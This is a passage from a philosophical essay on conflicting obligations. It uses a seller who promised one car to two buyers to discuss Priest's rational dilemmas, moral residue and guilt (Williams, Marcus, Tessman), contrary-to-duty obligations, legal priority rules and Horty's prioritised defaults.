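Most philosophers who write about the problem look for a mistake in one of the arguments. Priest treats it as a rational dilemma, in which she ought to take only one box and ought to take both. If he is right, the problem has the same structure as the seller's. She could also take neither box, which would break both requirements. Priest's remark about λ would apply here too: she ought to do both, she cannot, and that's life. She will still leave with some money, but she has no advice about which option to choose.

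Critics can deny that both requirements are still in force. *Epistemic Oughts and Epistemic Dilemmas* distinguishes a dilemma from a mere conflict of norms, in which one norm outweighs the other or removes its basis. For example, a person may have some reason to trust what she is told and a better reason not to, and then she knows what to do. People who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem usually say something similar, that the predictor's record is evidence about what is in the closed box but gives the woman no reason to leave $1,000 behind. Priest needs both arguments to keep their force when she considers them together, which the two sides dispute.

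Another response is to restrict the reasoning. In *Self reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, Gaifman (1999) proposes a principle against circularity in choices, modelled on the restrictions that Russell and others used against the logical paradoxes. The principle limits how people may predict their own choices. The woman seems to risk such a circle, because she infers what is in the box from what she is going to do, and decides what to do from what she thinks is in the box. Priest prefers to accept the result of the reasoning, much as he does with the paradoxes.

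Christensen (2021), in *Embracing Epistemic Dilemmas*, sets aside Newcomb's problem and self-referential puzzles, and looks for dilemmas in cases that do not seem paradoxical. This is a sensible way to try to show that dilemmas exist, since a reader can always suspect that a paradox contains a trick, and the seller's two contracts contain none.

### A paradox about one's own rejection

One puzzle Christensen mentions comes from Brouwer's *A Paradox of Rejection* (2014). It bears on Priest because it concerns rejection directly, without using any notion of truth. Let R be the sentence "I reject R", and suppose that Ada, who knows her own mind perfectly, considers it. The reasoning goes roughly as follows.

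If Ada rejects R, she knows that she does, and therefore accepts that she rejects R. But R is the claim that she rejects R, so she both accepts and rejects it. If she does not reject R, she knows that too. She then has the best possible evidence against R and ought to reject it.

A dialetheist might object to the last step, because evidence for ¬R is not always a reason to reject R. Ada could accept ¬R and remain agnostic about R. But this would be reasonable only if she suspected that she both rejects R and does not. Priest thinks it very doubtful that anyone can both believe and not believe the same thing, and it seems no easier to both reject and not reject it. By his rule, Ada should therefore treat the contradiction as improbable and reject R, which brings back the first problem.

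After considering several responses, Brouwer concludes that we should accept that even an ideal thinker would have some cognitive shortfall. This is similar in spirit to Priest's "C'est la vie". It also gives us a reason to doubt that rejection will always work smoothly where negation does not. Brouwer notes that classical logicians, intuitionists and dialetheists disagree about when a person may accept or reject both a claim and its negation. The paradox doesn't depend much on their answers.

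### From judging to intending

Priest admits that he has no exact account of how belief connects with action. Some critics say that no behaviour would be appropriate to believing a contradiction, so nobody can really believe one. Priest replies by describing a lawyer who believes that the law is inconsistent and wins a case in Perth on Monday by relying on *a* and another in Sydney on Wednesday by relying on ¬*a*. The lawyer can act on both halves of the contradiction because he has two cases, but the seller has only one car, which both buyers want on Friday.

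One could extend Priest's view to the seller's situation by starting from his remark that nobody can do something and refuse to do it at the same time. Delivering the car to Ann and not delivering it exclude each other, as accepting and rejecting do, but they leave no third option like agnosticism. Someone who is agnostic about λ can wait years for a better argument, but if the seller is still undecided at midnight on Friday, she has failed to deliver to Ann.

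Intention comes between judgement and action. Many philosophers accept a norm, often called the enkratic principle after the Greek word for self-control, that rational people intend to do what they judge they ought to do. Someone who concludes that she ought to see a dentist, and who has no intention of seeing one, has gone wrong somewhere. Applied to the seller and the clause against Ann, the norm has an awkward result:

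1. The seller accepts O*a* and O¬*a*.
2. If she accepts that she ought to do something, she ought to intend to do it.
3. She ought to intend to deliver the car to Ann, and she ought to intend not to.

Accepting O¬*a* doesn't interfere with accepting O*a*, so believing in both duties did not cause this difficulty. Intentions, however, do interfere with each other. A seller who intends to deliver the car to Ann has settled on doing it, and so fills the tank and tells her when to be at home. He would do none of this if he had settled on not delivering it. People sometimes have incompatible intentions, as when they make two appointments for the same hour, but only until they notice the clash. The two sales lead to the same conflict between intentions.

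She could accept line 3 as another rational dilemma, which would fit Priest's reply to Smiley. This is coherent, but it leaves her with two duties to form intentions as well as two duties about the car, and no idea which to fulfil in either case.

One could also read the norm as forbidding only the combination of judging that one ought to do something and not intending to do it. A person can then satisfy it either by forming the intention or by giving up the judgement. The seller could give up her belief that she owes Ben anything, but she has his contract, and the fact that giving up the belief would make her Friday easier is not evidence that the contract is invalid.

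A more plausible reading restricts the norm to what a person judges she ought to do once she has considered everything. Suppose a doctor has promised to meet a friend for lunch but stops to treat an injured cyclist. She doesn't seem irrational for no longer intending to be at lunch. She still thinks she had a duty to her friend, but she doesn't think that lunch is what she ought to do overall. On this reading, accepting O*a* and O¬*a* doesn't require incompatible intentions. It doesn't produce any intention about the car either, because the seller hasn't judged which duty to act on and would need a choice rule to do so.

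She can still form some intentions. Nothing conflicts with her duty to Cal, so she can conclude that she ought to return his tool and intend to do it. She can also intend to deliver the car to Ann or Ben, which is enough to keep her away from the river. That intention lets her start preparing, just as someone who intends to drive to France or Spain can buy petrol, but she eventually has to choose between Ann and Ben.

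### Rejecting a norm and choosing between two

Rejection can help when one of the norms is bad. Suppose the lawyer discovers that somebody forged the seller's signature on Ben's contract. He now has good reason to reject O*b*, and doing so ends the conflict. He can also reject Cal's claim that she ought to shoot the buyers, because no contract or law supports it.

The low probability of contradictions is a reason to doubt apparent ones in some legal cases. In Jan's case, a judge should look hard for an unwritten exception before accepting that she both has and lacks a duty not to vote. This reason is weaker in law than in most subjects, because Priest counts law among the few in which true contradictions occur. The low probability of contradictions doesn't help the seller, because her duties conflict without contradicting each other, and a person could easily sign two contracts she cannot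 both keep.

If both contracts are genuine, the lawyer has good reason to accept each duty and no reason to reject either. If the seller rejected Ben's claim just to have a single duty to act on, she would be mistaken about what she signed, and she could have rejected Ann's claim on the same grounds. Priest's method of weighing a theory against its consequences doesn't help, because it weighs evidence. Better evidence that Ann's contract is genuine can make the lawyer more confident that the seller owes Ann the car, but it doesn't show how much that duty matters compared with the duty to Ben.

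The seller can therefore act against a duty without rejecting it. She can hand Ann the keys on Friday while still accepting, correctly, that she ought to have delivered the car to Ben.

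## Regret, guilt and repair after an unmet duty

Suppose the seller delivers the car to Ben on Friday and returns Cal's tool. Ann does not get the car, although the seller had a duty to deliver it to her. Philosophers use the term "moral residue" for what an unmet duty leaves behind. It can be a feeling, such as regret or guilt, which some philosophers treat as evidence that both of the original duties were real. It can also be a further duty, such as a duty to apologise or pay compensation, which would help Ann more than the seller's feelings would.

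### Regret, agent-regret and guilt

In his essay "Moral Luck" (reproduced on the website Information Philosopher), Bernard Williams describes regret as the thought that things would have been better otherwise. Anyone who knows of a situation can regret it, so Ann's neighbour can regret that Ann has no car.

Williams uses the term "agent-regret" for regret that people can feel only about their own actions, or actions they took part in. His example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. A passenger in the cab may be horrified, but the driver will feel something different, because he was driving. People will rightly try to comfort him by saying he could not have prevented it, but they would have doubts about a driver who accepted this too readily.

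Agent-regret also affects what people do. The driver may look for a way to make amends to the family, even if only a symbolic one. But someone can be willing to pay for damage without feeling any agent-regret. Williams's test is whether the agent would still be uneasy if insurance covered the loss and somebody else had paid the premiums. If not, he regards the damage only as a cost that he ought in fairness to bear. A driver who has dented a parked car might well be satisfied, but one who has killed a child would not.

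On the usual account, a person who feels agent-regret regrets her action because she regrets its result. Wojtowicz, in *The Purity of Agent-Regret*, argues that she need not regret the result. This seems right for some broken promises. If Ann finds a better and cheaper car on Saturday and is delighted, the seller can be glad about how things turned out and still regret breaking her promise to Ann.

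According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who feels guilt or remorse believes that she has done something wrong and takes responsibility for it. Regret does not require this belief. Strength does not distinguish the feelings, since regret can be intense and remorse mild.

A duty of repair is separate from regret and guilt. The seller can owe Ann money without feeling either, and she can feel terrible about someone she doesn't owe anything.

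### Why an unmet duty outlasts the choice

The best-known argument about residue comes from Williams's 1965 essay "Ethical Consistency", reprinted in *Problems of the Self*. He compares conflicts of duty with conflicts between beliefs and conflicts between desires.

Suppose a woman believes that a certain man became a minister in the British government of October 1964 and that he is a Conservative. She then learns that no minister in that government was a Conservative, which immediately gives her a reason to doubt one of her beliefs. If she decides that he is not a Conservative, nothing of her old belief remains. She may be sorry to lose it, but only because she wanted it to be true, like a father who finally has to accept that his son did not survive a shipwreck.

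Desires, by contrast, can conflict without weakening. A thirsty man is sitting comfortably and his drinks are in another room. When he realises that he cannot both stay in his chair and have a drink, he still wants each as much as before. If he stays, he may go on wanting the drink or regret having missed it. His desire for a drink is enough to explain his regret.

Williams thinks duties resemble desires in both respects. When the seller realises she has only one car, neither contract seems less binding. When she chooses Ben, she does not feel that she has corrected a mistake about Ann. She may regret breaking her promise to Ann and try to make it up to her, even if she is convinced she acted for the best.

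Williams's extreme case is Agamemnon, who kills his daughter so that the Greek fleet can sail to Troy. Williams says that only a glib moralist would call him irrational for lying awake afterwards. Agamemnon lies awake because he is certain of what he has done, not because he doubts his choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams* suggest that "regret" is too cool a word for this and prefer "anguish" and "torment". They avoid "guilt" and "remorse" because both imply self-blame.

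Williams doubts that this distress can be neatly separated from duty, even if a sceptic attributes it to a natural dislike of causing pain. If a man thinks he ought not to cause needless suffering, his distress at causing it partly expresses that thought. The sceptic's explanation also fails for promises. The seller has not hurt Ann physically, and the seller would have no reason to regret breaking a promise unless she thought promises matter.

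Williams uses these observations against two earlier theories. W. D. Ross held that a conflict contains two prima facie duties, of which at most one is an actual duty. Ross allowed that the other could still create further obligations, but Williams finds it obscure how it could if it was never an actual duty. R. M. Hare held that a person who meets a conflict has to revise at least one of her principles so that they no longer clash in cases of that kind. But the seller should learn from Friday not to sell one car twice, and it would be odd if she learned instead that her contract with Ann had contained an exception all along.

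Someone whose desires keep conflicting can try to want less without being inconsistent, though this may make her life poorer. But she cannot deal with moral conflicts by ceasing to care, because a moral claim is by its nature something she may not ignore. Williams concludes that moral conflicts are "neither systematically avoidable, nor all soluble without remainder".

Williams therefore wants a logic in which both duties can hold. He keeps "ought implies can" and gives up aggregation, so the seller ought to make each delivery but has no duty to make both. Other evaluations work the same way. For example, Tom may want to marry Susan and want to marry Joan without wanting to marry both. Williams claims only to have shown that aggregation is not self-evident, not to have refuted it. Beirlaen objects that ordinary reasoning often needs the rule. This objection is compatible with Williams's claim,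 but not with dropping the rule altogether.

Keeping "ought implies can" makes residue hard to explain. Once Ben has the car, the seller cannot deliver it to Ann, so it seems that she no longer ought to. She would then have escaped one duty by performing the other. Williams replies that this reasoning would also wrongly excuse a man who had made it impossible to keep a promise by doing something he liked better. It follows only that the seller no longer ought to deliver the car to Ann after Ben has it, and it can still be true that she ought to have done so.

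She would probably not say "I ought to have delivered to Ann", because this suggests that she would choose differently if she had another chance. Williams explains this by distinguishing the "ought" of a duty from the "ought" in "What ought I to do?" Suppose she asks two friends this second question. One gives her moral reasons for delivering to Ben, and the other tells her to forget both Ann and Ben and go to the cinema. Both have answered her question, and the second has not denied that she has duties. Similarly, she can decide to deliver to Ben without denying that she had a duty to Ann.

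### Whether guilt proves that a dilemma is real

Later philosophers turned these remarks into an argument for the existence of moral dilemmas. The version in the *Moral Dilemmas* entry concerns Sartre's student, who must either join the Free French or stay with his mother. It uses guilt where Williams mostly spoke of regret:

1. If the student joins the Free French, he will feel guilty about leaving his mother. If he stays, he will feel guilty about not fighting.
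2. His guilt would be fitting in either case, and equally so.
3. Guilt is fitting only if a person has done something wrong.
4. Therefore the student will do something wrong whichever he chooses.

McConnell and Earl Conee object to the second premise. McConnell argues that regret is fitting whenever something good has been lost or something bad has happened, even if nobody could have avoided it. In an example from Edmund Santurri, an army medic can save a soldier's life only by amputating his leg with too little anaesthetic. She will intensely regret the pain she causes, but she has no reason to think that she has done wrong. The student's bad feelings might be of this kind. A defender of dilemmas who insists that the student should feel guilt is assuming that he has done wrong, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

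This is a good objection to the argument as a proof. McConnell's own account of the feelings is less convincing. He says nobody can regret having done the most rational thing, though one can regret being in a situation with only bad options. But the seller apologises to Ann for breaking their contract, and it would be strange if she apologised only for the shortage of cars.

Fives (2024) raises a different objection, that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a defeated reason. The doctor misses lunch with her friend to treat the injured cyclist. If the cyclist's need defeated her reason to be at lunch, it is unclear why missing it should still trouble her. One possible answer is that the promise gave her friend a claim on her, and the friend did nothing to lose it. The objection has less force in the seller's case, because nothing defeated her reason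 to deliver to Ann.

Other critics dispute the third premise. Philippa Foot argued in 1983 that feeling guilty does not show that a person has done wrong, or even that she believes she has. Someone whose parents taught her never to waste food may feel guilty about leaving half a meal, though she knows it harms nobody. The encyclopedia adds that if moral emotions are automatic responses, people are likely to feel them whenever they break a norm that usually binds them, even with good reason.

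Some guilt without fault seems reasonable. In an example of McConnell's, Bill is driving carefully when a boy on a sledge shoots out from a side street, and Bill's car runs over and kills him. Bill could not have seen the boy, but he feels something like guilt. We would be disturbed if he said, correctly, that he had nothing to feel guilty about and owed the parents no apology. Sussman (2014) goes further and suggests that a blameless driver should be moved to seek forgiveness, although we would tell him that there is nothing to forgive. Sussman also suggests that something would be wrong if the driver worked this out before we told him. On this view, the virtuous response seems to involve some confusion.

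These cases show that "fitting" is ambiguous. Guilt may be fitting because it is accurate, meaning the person has done wrong, or because it reflects well on the person, as Bill's guilt does on him. If "fitting" means "accurate", the third premise is true, but the second assumes that the student does wrong whatever he does. If it means that the guilt reflects well on the person, the second premise is plausible, but Bill is a counterexample to the third. The argument works only if both premises are true in the same sense of "fitting".

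The argument for moral dilemmas also fails if it appeals to a duty of repair instead of guilt, since such a duty can arise when nobody has done wrong. Ross thought that someone who breaks a minor promise in order to help a person in need should make it up to the promisee, although she has done nothing wrong. In Simon Blackburn's example, which involves no conflict, a coach rightly picks Agnes for the team instead of Belinda, then encourages Belinda and gives her some tips because that is basic decency. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) accepts that breaking an obligation can leave a need to explain, apologise or compensate, but denies that this establishes a dilemma unless there are also grounds for blame or guilt.

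Cholbi (2016), in *The denial of moral dilemmas as a regulative ideal*, explains self-reproach in a way that does not depend on whether dilemmas exist. He compares moral deliberation to science as Kant understood it. Scientists look for a unified theory by assuming, without knowing, that there is one. Similarly, people deliberate on the assumption that every dilemma has an answer. When they cannot find it, their self-reproach reflects the failure of their hope of finding one. This may explain part of what the student feels. It is a poor explanation of why the seller should telephone Ann, since the seller's failure to find an answer is not what left Ann without a car.

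### Replies on behalf of guilt

Ruth Barcan Marcus holds that a person in a dilemma is guilty whatever they do, and that "guilt" is the right word for what they feel. Guilt also has a purpose in her view, because people who could dismiss it as a mistake would have less reason to follow her principle of arranging their lives so that duties do not conflict.

Patricia Greenspan agrees with Marcus that there are real dilemmas but doubts that guilt is fitting in all of them. In her example, a doctor ought to save each of two patients who need him equally but can save only one. She finds it implausible that he is guilty whichever he saves. She thinks Marcus's claim about guilt better fits other cases, such as Sophie's choice between her children. The difference may be that the doctor only fails to help someone, whereas Sophie has to condemn one child to save the other.

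Rosalind Hursthouse, in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), distinguishes deciding rightly from doing something one can be pleased with. She imagines a man who has fathered children with two women after promising to marry each of them. If it would be worse to abandon one of them than the other, he decides rightly by marrying her, but he still has nothing to be proud of. The seller's position is similar, though less sordid. Because the two contracts were equal, nobody could fault her for choosing Ben on Friday, but she should not expect praise for keeping only one of her two promises.

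Lisa Tessman replies that some moral requirements are non-negotiable. A requirement is negotiable if some other good can make up for a failure to meet it. It is non-negotiable if breaking it causes a loss that nobody should have to bear and that no benefit can counterbalance. When two non-negotiable requirements conflict, the agent fails morally whatever she does. This would explain why Sophie's guilt does not seem to be a mistake. But Tessman argues from the nature of the requirements, not from Sophie's feelings, so her argument supports the second premise of the residue argument only for someone who already accepts that such requirements exist. It also helps little with the seller's case, because the duty to honor a contract for a used car is highly negotiable.

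The seller's case does not depend on the residue argument, because her duties rest on two contracts. By the default test, a court would hold her in breach of her contract with Ann, however she felt about it. Priest also denies that an unmet obligation always brings blame, giving the example of a man who cannot repay his loan. If Priest is right, an agent can have two conflicting obligations and break one without being guilty of anything. Philosophers who require grounds for guilt are therefore asking for more than a conflict of obligations.

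The seller should probably feel some guilt, but mainly for signing two contracts on Monday when she knew she could not keep both. Williams distinguishes reproaching oneself for getting into a conflict from regretting what one did in it. If her agent had signed with Ben without her knowledge, she would have no reason to reproach herself for what happened on Monday. But she would still have broken Ann's contract on Friday, and she could feel agent-regret about that.

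### What the seller owes Ann

The seller's first duty of repair begins before the breach. As soon as she decides to deliver the car to Ben, she should tell Ann, so that Ann does not wait at home on Friday and has time to look for another car. The call will be unpleasant, but delaying it makes Ann's position worse.

The seller should then return any money Ann has paid. If the price was $5,000 and Ann paid a $1,000 deposit, the seller owes her the $1,000 back because Ann did not get the car. This refund does not yet compensate Ann for anything.

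Compensation should put Ann, as far as money can, where she would have been if the seller had kept the contract. If a similar car costs $5,600 and Ann spends $100 hiring one in the meantime, she is $700 worse off. The seller therefore owes her $1,700 altogether. If the seller had told her early, Ann might not have needed the hired car, and the seller would then have owed $100 less.

Suppose the seller's insurer sends Ann a cheque for the full amount. Williams's test is whether this would settle the seller's unease. It should settle her unease about the $100, since Ann doesn't care who pays for the hired car. But the seller must still apologise and explain why she sold the car twice, which an insurer cannot do for her.

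Ann does not have to accept the seller's explanation. In "Moral Luck", Williams argues that an act can be justified overall and still wrong somebody, and that the people it wrongs may properly refuse the justification. He has political decisions in mind, but the point applies to Ann. The seller did have to disappoint one of them, but Ann can truthfully reply that this is no comfort to her. The seller should therefore apologise without demanding to be forgiven. She may also owe Ben an apology, because she exposed him to the same risk, although he was lucky.

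If the seller had chosen Ann, she would owe Ben the same kinds of repair. Cal is owed nothing, since he has his tool.

### Writing down a duty that begins with a breach

All these duties to Ann depend on the seller's failure to deliver. Logicians use the term "contrary-to-duty obligation" for a duty that applies when someone breaks another duty. Such obligations are hard to express with the operator O. Let *r* stand for "the seller compensates Ann".

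The formula O(if ¬*a*, then *r*) does not capture a duty to do *r* after failing to do *a*. In standard deontic logic, "if ¬*a*, then *r*" means the same as "*a* or *r*". O*a* therefore already implies the formula whatever *r* stands for, whether compensating Ann or shooting both buyers, which is Ross's paradox again.

Another possibility is to write "if ¬*a*, then O*r*". Given the breach, the lawyer can now infer that the seller ought to compensate Ann. But in 1963 Roderick Chisholm showed that formulas of this kind create conflicts where there are none. Let *w* stand for "the seller tells Ann to wait at home for the car". The seller seems to be in the following position:

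1. O*a* (she ought to deliver to Ann)
2. O(if *a*, then *w*) (it ought to be that if she delivers, she tells Ann to wait)
3. If ¬*a*, then O¬*w* (if she does not deliver, she ought not to tell Ann to wait)
4. ¬*a* (she does not deliver)
5. O*w* (from 1 and 2, by aggregation and inheritance)
6. O¬*w* (from 3 and 4)

So she ought to tell Ann to wait and ought not to. This conflict isn't real, because she plainly ought not to make Ann wait for a car that isn't coming, though a paraconsistent logic would stop it from spreading. If "if *a*, then *w*" means "¬*a* or *w*", line 5 does not follow in LP, because the step uses disjunctive syllogism inside O. But the same step also fails for an honest seller with one car and one buyer, who certainly ought to tell her buyer when to be at home.

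Thomason's answer about deadlines, which Priest adopts, solves part of the problem. At midnight on Friday the duty to deliver ends and the duty to compensate begins, so the seller never has both. The answer doesn't work for the telephone call, because she should make it on Thursday, when she can still deliver to Ann and has a duty to do so.

A better solution is a two-place operator, O(*q* | *p*), which means "given that *p*, it ought to be that *q*". It can be defined using the comparison behind the disjunctive account, on which one option is worse than another if it breaks all the same norms and at least one more. O(*q* | *p*) then holds when *q* is true in every option that satisfies *p*, except those that are worse than another option that satisfies *p*.

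To apply this, the lawyer adds two norms to his list. One requires the seller to compensate Ann if she breaks Ann's contract, and the other requires her to compensate Ben if she breaks his. The contracts stay on the list, so the new norms do not replace them with a duty to either deliver or pay. Some of the seller's options follow, and in each she returns Cal's tool.

| What the seller does | Norms she breaks |
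|---|---|
| Delivers to Ann and compensates Ben | Ben's contract |
| Delivers to Ben and compensates Ann | Ann's contract |
| Delivers to Ben and pays Ann nothing | Ann's contract and the duty to compensate Ann |
| Keeps the car and compensates both | Ann's contract and Ben's contract |

If Ann does not get the car, delivering to Ben and compensating Ann is better than the last two options in the table. Therefore O(*r* | ¬*a*) and O(*b* | ¬*a*) hold, meaning that if the seller does not deliver to Ann, she ought to compensate Ann and deliver to Ben. O(*s* | ¬*a*) does not hold, because the seller can do both without shooting anyone.

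The false conflict about waiting also disappears. If the list includes a norm requiring her to tell Ann correctly whether to expect the car, O(*w* | *a*) and O(¬*w* | ¬*a*) both hold, but they apply in different circumstances.

The two-place operator does not excuse the breach. A father who tells his son never to climb the tree, and to hold on tight if he does, has not given him permission to climb. In the same way, O(*r* | ¬*a*) specifies what the seller ought to do if she fails Ann, while O*a* still means that she ought not to fail her. Duties of repair can also form a chain. If the seller doesn't pay the compensation on time, she may owe interest on it.

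But none of this favours either buyer, since the first two options in the table each break one contract. Whichever contract she breaks, the seller must then carry out the duties of repair to complete her choice properly.

### Whether expected regret can guide the choice

The seller could still try to choose by predicting how she would feel afterward. On Thursday night she might imagine having disappointed Ann, then imagine having disappointed Ben, and pick the option she would regret less.

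The regret the seller would actually feel is a bad guide to what she should do. Ben may live next door, where she would see his reproach every day, while Ann lives in another town. She may like Ann more, or quickly forget other people's losses. If actual regret determined the right choice, a callous seller could justify almost anything.

The seller should therefore ask how much regret would be fitting after each breach, which depends on how bad that breach would be. More regret is fitting after disappointing Ann only if Ann has the stronger claim or would suffer the greater loss. The seller would have to judge that first, and once she has, she no longer needs to consider regret to make her choice.

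Imagining regret can still help her notice relevant facts. While she rehearses the call to Ann, she may remember that Ann mentioned a hospital appointment. The appointment would have been just as relevant if she had found it in her diary.

John Rawls gives expected self-reproach a larger role. He advises a rational person to act so that he "need never blame himself no matter how things finally transpire". This advice is about deliberating well when planning one's own life, since nobody can guarantee a good result. The seller can deliberate well by reading the contracts carefully and asking both buyers what they need. But if the contracts are equal, she may still not know whom to choose, even after deliberating perfectly.

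Rawls's advice rests on the idea that a person is answerable to her later self. Williams objects that this later self is not an independent judge, because earlier choices help to form it. His example is a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who leaves his family in order to paint. If he succeeds, his success will have made his life worthwhile and he will not fundamentally regret leaving, but if he fails as a painter, he will regret it. He cannot consult either later self beforehand, and each would judge by standards that the choice had helped to create. Selling a used car seldom changes anyone so deeply, but a small version of the problem remains. If the seller delivers the car to Ben and they become friends, she will probably be glad that she chose him, and the same might have happened with Ann.

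Expected guilt is even less useful to someone who accepts the residue argument. The argument's second premise requires guilt to be equally fitting whichever option the agent takes, so comparing the two amounts of guilt cannot help her choose. The comparison would give her some guidance only if more guilt were fitting after one choice than after the other, and then the premise would be false in her case.

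The seller can make a more definite comparison by asking how well she could repair each buyer's loss. Suppose Ben wants the car for a race next month and could easily buy another by then. Ann needs it on Friday to reach the hospital, and no other car is available. The seller can make up Ben's loss with a few hundred dollars, but a refund on Saturday will not get Ann to an appointment on Friday. This difference is a good reason to deliver to Ann, and the seller can recognize it without imagining how she herself will feel afterwards.

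## How priority and weighing rules select an action

The formulas O*a* and O*b* leave out Ann's hospital appointment. To act on it, the seller needs to add a choice rule to her norms, which selects an act when they conflict. A priority rule ranks norms, and the higher one prevails. A weighing rule assigns strengths to norms or reasons and compares the totals.

People who have to act on unreliable information have a similar need. The logic in *A logic for reasoning with inconsistent knowledge* (2024) can resolve an inconsistency if someone ranks the premises by reliability. Without a ranking, it generates all the largest consistent sets of premises. The paper suggests that accepting both sides may be fine for scientific theories about different domains, but that a system that has to act does better to believe only one of the conflicting sources. The seller also has to act, but she can deliver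 to Ann and still believe in Ben's contract.

### Higher, later and more specific law

Under lawyers' main priority rules, a higher law prevails over a lower one (*lex superior*), a later law over an earlier one (*lex posterior*), and a specific law over a general one (*lex specialis*).

Priest ranks customary law lowest, then case law, then legislation. The Australian High Court followed a similar ranking in cases such as *Miller v Miller*. The court concluded that people cannot assert a common law right to the extent that this would be inconsistent with a statute's purpose.

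The rule that a later law overrides an earlier one would help the car owner who must change his registration plates on 1 January but may not work on Sundays. If the legislature banned Sunday work in 1950 and passed the law on plates in 1990, he may change them even when 1 January is a Sunday. The rule makes sense because a legislature can repeal its own laws, so it can also repeal part of one by passing another that conflicts with it.

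The rule that a specific law prevails over a general one has a different justification. Suppose one law requires sellers to deliver on the agreed date, and another forbids sellers of cars with faulty brakes to deliver them before repairing the brakes. The law about dates covers every case that the law about brakes covers. If the general law prevailed, the specific one would never make any difference, and the legislature would have passed it for nothing.

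A study by the United Nations' International Law Commission distinguishes specific laws that apply a general rule from specific laws that are exceptions to it. Only the exceptions need a priority rule. A law that fishmongers must deliver within a day might apply a general duty to deliver within a reasonable time, and a fishmonger can obey both by delivering within a day. The law about brakes is an exception, because a seller whose brakes are still faulty on the agreed date cannot obey both laws.

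The rule favoring more specific laws cannot resolve the conflict in Jan's constitution. One clause concerns women and the other property holders. Neither is a special case of the other, because some women hold no property and some property holders are men. The same is true of the traffic rules about sex and age.

None of these rules helps the seller, because her contracts have the same rank and neither is more specific. If Ann signed at ten and Ben at three, it would still be a mistake to prefer Ben under the rule about later laws. A legislature can repeal its own statutes, but the seller cannot release herself from Ann's contract by signing another one. If the time mattered at all, it would be more natural to favour Ann, since the seller had already committed the car to her.

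Legal theorists sometimes add a rule that favours the norm with greater social importance. This could help Ann, because getting patients to hospital matters more than getting drivers to races. But judges cannot read importance off the documents as they can rank or date, so this rule already requires a good deal of weighing.

### When a judge has to make new law

Jan's case is Priest's example of priority rules failing to resolve a conflict. Even a clear statement of the legislators' intent does not always settle the matter, because judges sometimes follow the letter of a law even when doing so plainly goes against the law's spirit. A judge who has no legal ground for preferring either clause must still decide whether Jan may vote, so he has to rely on grounds outside the law, which Priest calls socio-political. After the ruling, lawyers can treat the losing clause as having an exception,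 at least until a higher court overrules the judge or the legislature passes a new law.

The claim that the judge has no legal ground is the most open to challenge. Ronald Dworkin held that law includes principles as well as explicit rules, and that when those rules don't settle a case, a judge should look for the answer that best fits and justifies the whole body of law. On his view, the judge might find that the constitution as a whole favours wider voting rights, which would be a legal ground for letting Jan vote. Priest can answer that some constitutions support both sides equally, but Dworkin's view makes such cases rarer and makes it harder to tell whether a judge has discovered the law or made it.

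Priest notes that norms serve to regulate behaviour and that inconsistent norms can frustrate this purpose. Judges therefore have to settle some contradictions, but they can leave unresolved any that never affect practice. If a court leaves Jan's case open, polling officers don't know whether to admit her or any other woman who owns property. The traffic rules are worse, since drivers who act on them may be killed.

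Removing one contradiction can also create another, as Priest observes of legal reform. Suppose the judge decides that Jan may vote, but a statute allows officers to admit only people on the electoral roll, which lists only men. The officer now has a duty under the ruling to admit her and a duty under the statute to turn her away. Someone will have to amend the statute or apply *lex superior* again.

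The seller is less likely to get a ruling in time. If she delivers to Ben on Friday and Ann sues, the court can award damages without deciding which buyer the seller should have chosen. It would have to choose between them only if, before Friday, both asked for an order requiring delivery. Priest's argument implies that a judge with no legal reason to prefer either buyer would have to look outside the law, for example at Ann's appointment. The seller can do the same without waiting for a judge.

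### Horty's prioritised defaults

John Horty's theory of prioritised defaults spells out how a ranking removes options. A default in this theory is a rule that a person follows unless something defeats it, whereas in Priest's default test the word means a breach of duty. The theory uses a set of facts, a set of defaults, and a ranking that may leave some defaults unranked.

The facts are that the seller has signed both contracts and promised Cal his tool, and that the car cannot go to both buyers. Her defaults are:

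- If she has a contract with Ann, she delivers to Ann (*a*).
- If she has a contract with Ben, she delivers to Ben (*b*).
- If she has promised Cal his tool, she returns it (*c*).

She now considers a set of these defaults that she might act on, and asks which defaults are binding, given that set. A default is binding if it passes three tests:

1. Its condition holds, given the facts and the conclusions of the set.
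2. The facts and the conclusions of the set do not rule out its own conclusion.
3. No higher default whose condition also holds has a conclusion that rules out its own.

A set of defaults is acceptable if it contains exactly the defaults that are binding given that set. In a case this simple, the acceptable sets are what Horty calls proper scenarios.

Without a ranking, the third test makes no difference. Suppose the seller considers acting on the defaults for Ann and Cal. The conditions of all three defaults hold, but *a* and the facts about the car rule out *b*, so Ben's default fails the second test. The defaults for Ann and Cal pass, and they are exactly the ones in the set, so the set is acceptable. By the same reasoning, the set with the defaults for Ben and Cal is also acceptable.

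Suppose she then ranks Ann's default above Ben's because of the hospital. Ben's default now fails the third test, because Ann's default ranks higher, its condition holds, and its conclusion rules out delivery to Ben. The set with Ben and Cal is therefore no longer acceptable. The set with Ann and Cal is still acceptable, because no higher default conflicts with either of its members.

| Defaults in the set | Without a ranking | With Ann's default above Ben's |
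|---|---|---|
| Cal's | Not acceptable | Not acceptable |
| Ann's and Cal's | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Ben's and Cal's | Acceptable | Not acceptable |
| Ann's, Ben's and Cal's | Not acceptable | Not acceptable |

The set with only Cal's default fails because nothing in it rules out delivery to Ann, so Ann's default is binding but missing from the set. The seller therefore can't avoid the conflict by ignoring both buyers. The set with all three defaults fails because its conclusions contradict the facts about the car. Leaving out Cal's default never helps either.

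The ranking thus reduces the theory's outcomes from two to one. The seller didn't need to rank the promise to Cal, since it conflicts with nothing. She also didn't need to say how much more important Ann's contract is than Ben's.

She had to supply the ranking herself, but Horty also allows defaults whose conclusions are about priority. For example, she could adopt the default that a contract someone needs for medical care ranks above one someone needs for entertainment. She could then derive that Ann's contract comes first instead of assuming it, though she would still have to justify that default.

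### Ross on judging each case

In his 1930 book *The Right and the Good*, W. D. Ross listed several kinds of prima facie duty, including duties to keep promises, to make up for past wrongs, to return kindnesses, to help others and not to injure them. An act of any of these kinds is a prima facie duty. Ross did not think anyone could rank these duties in advance. An act is an actual duty if, of all the acts open to the agent, it has the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness.

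Ross thought that people can know the prima facie duties with certainty. But they can have only a more or less probable opinion about which act is their actual duty, since they may overlook some of an act's many features or misjudge their importance. He offered a few generalisations, for example that the duty not to injure people is usually more stringent than the duty to help them, but no formula for weighing the duties against each other.

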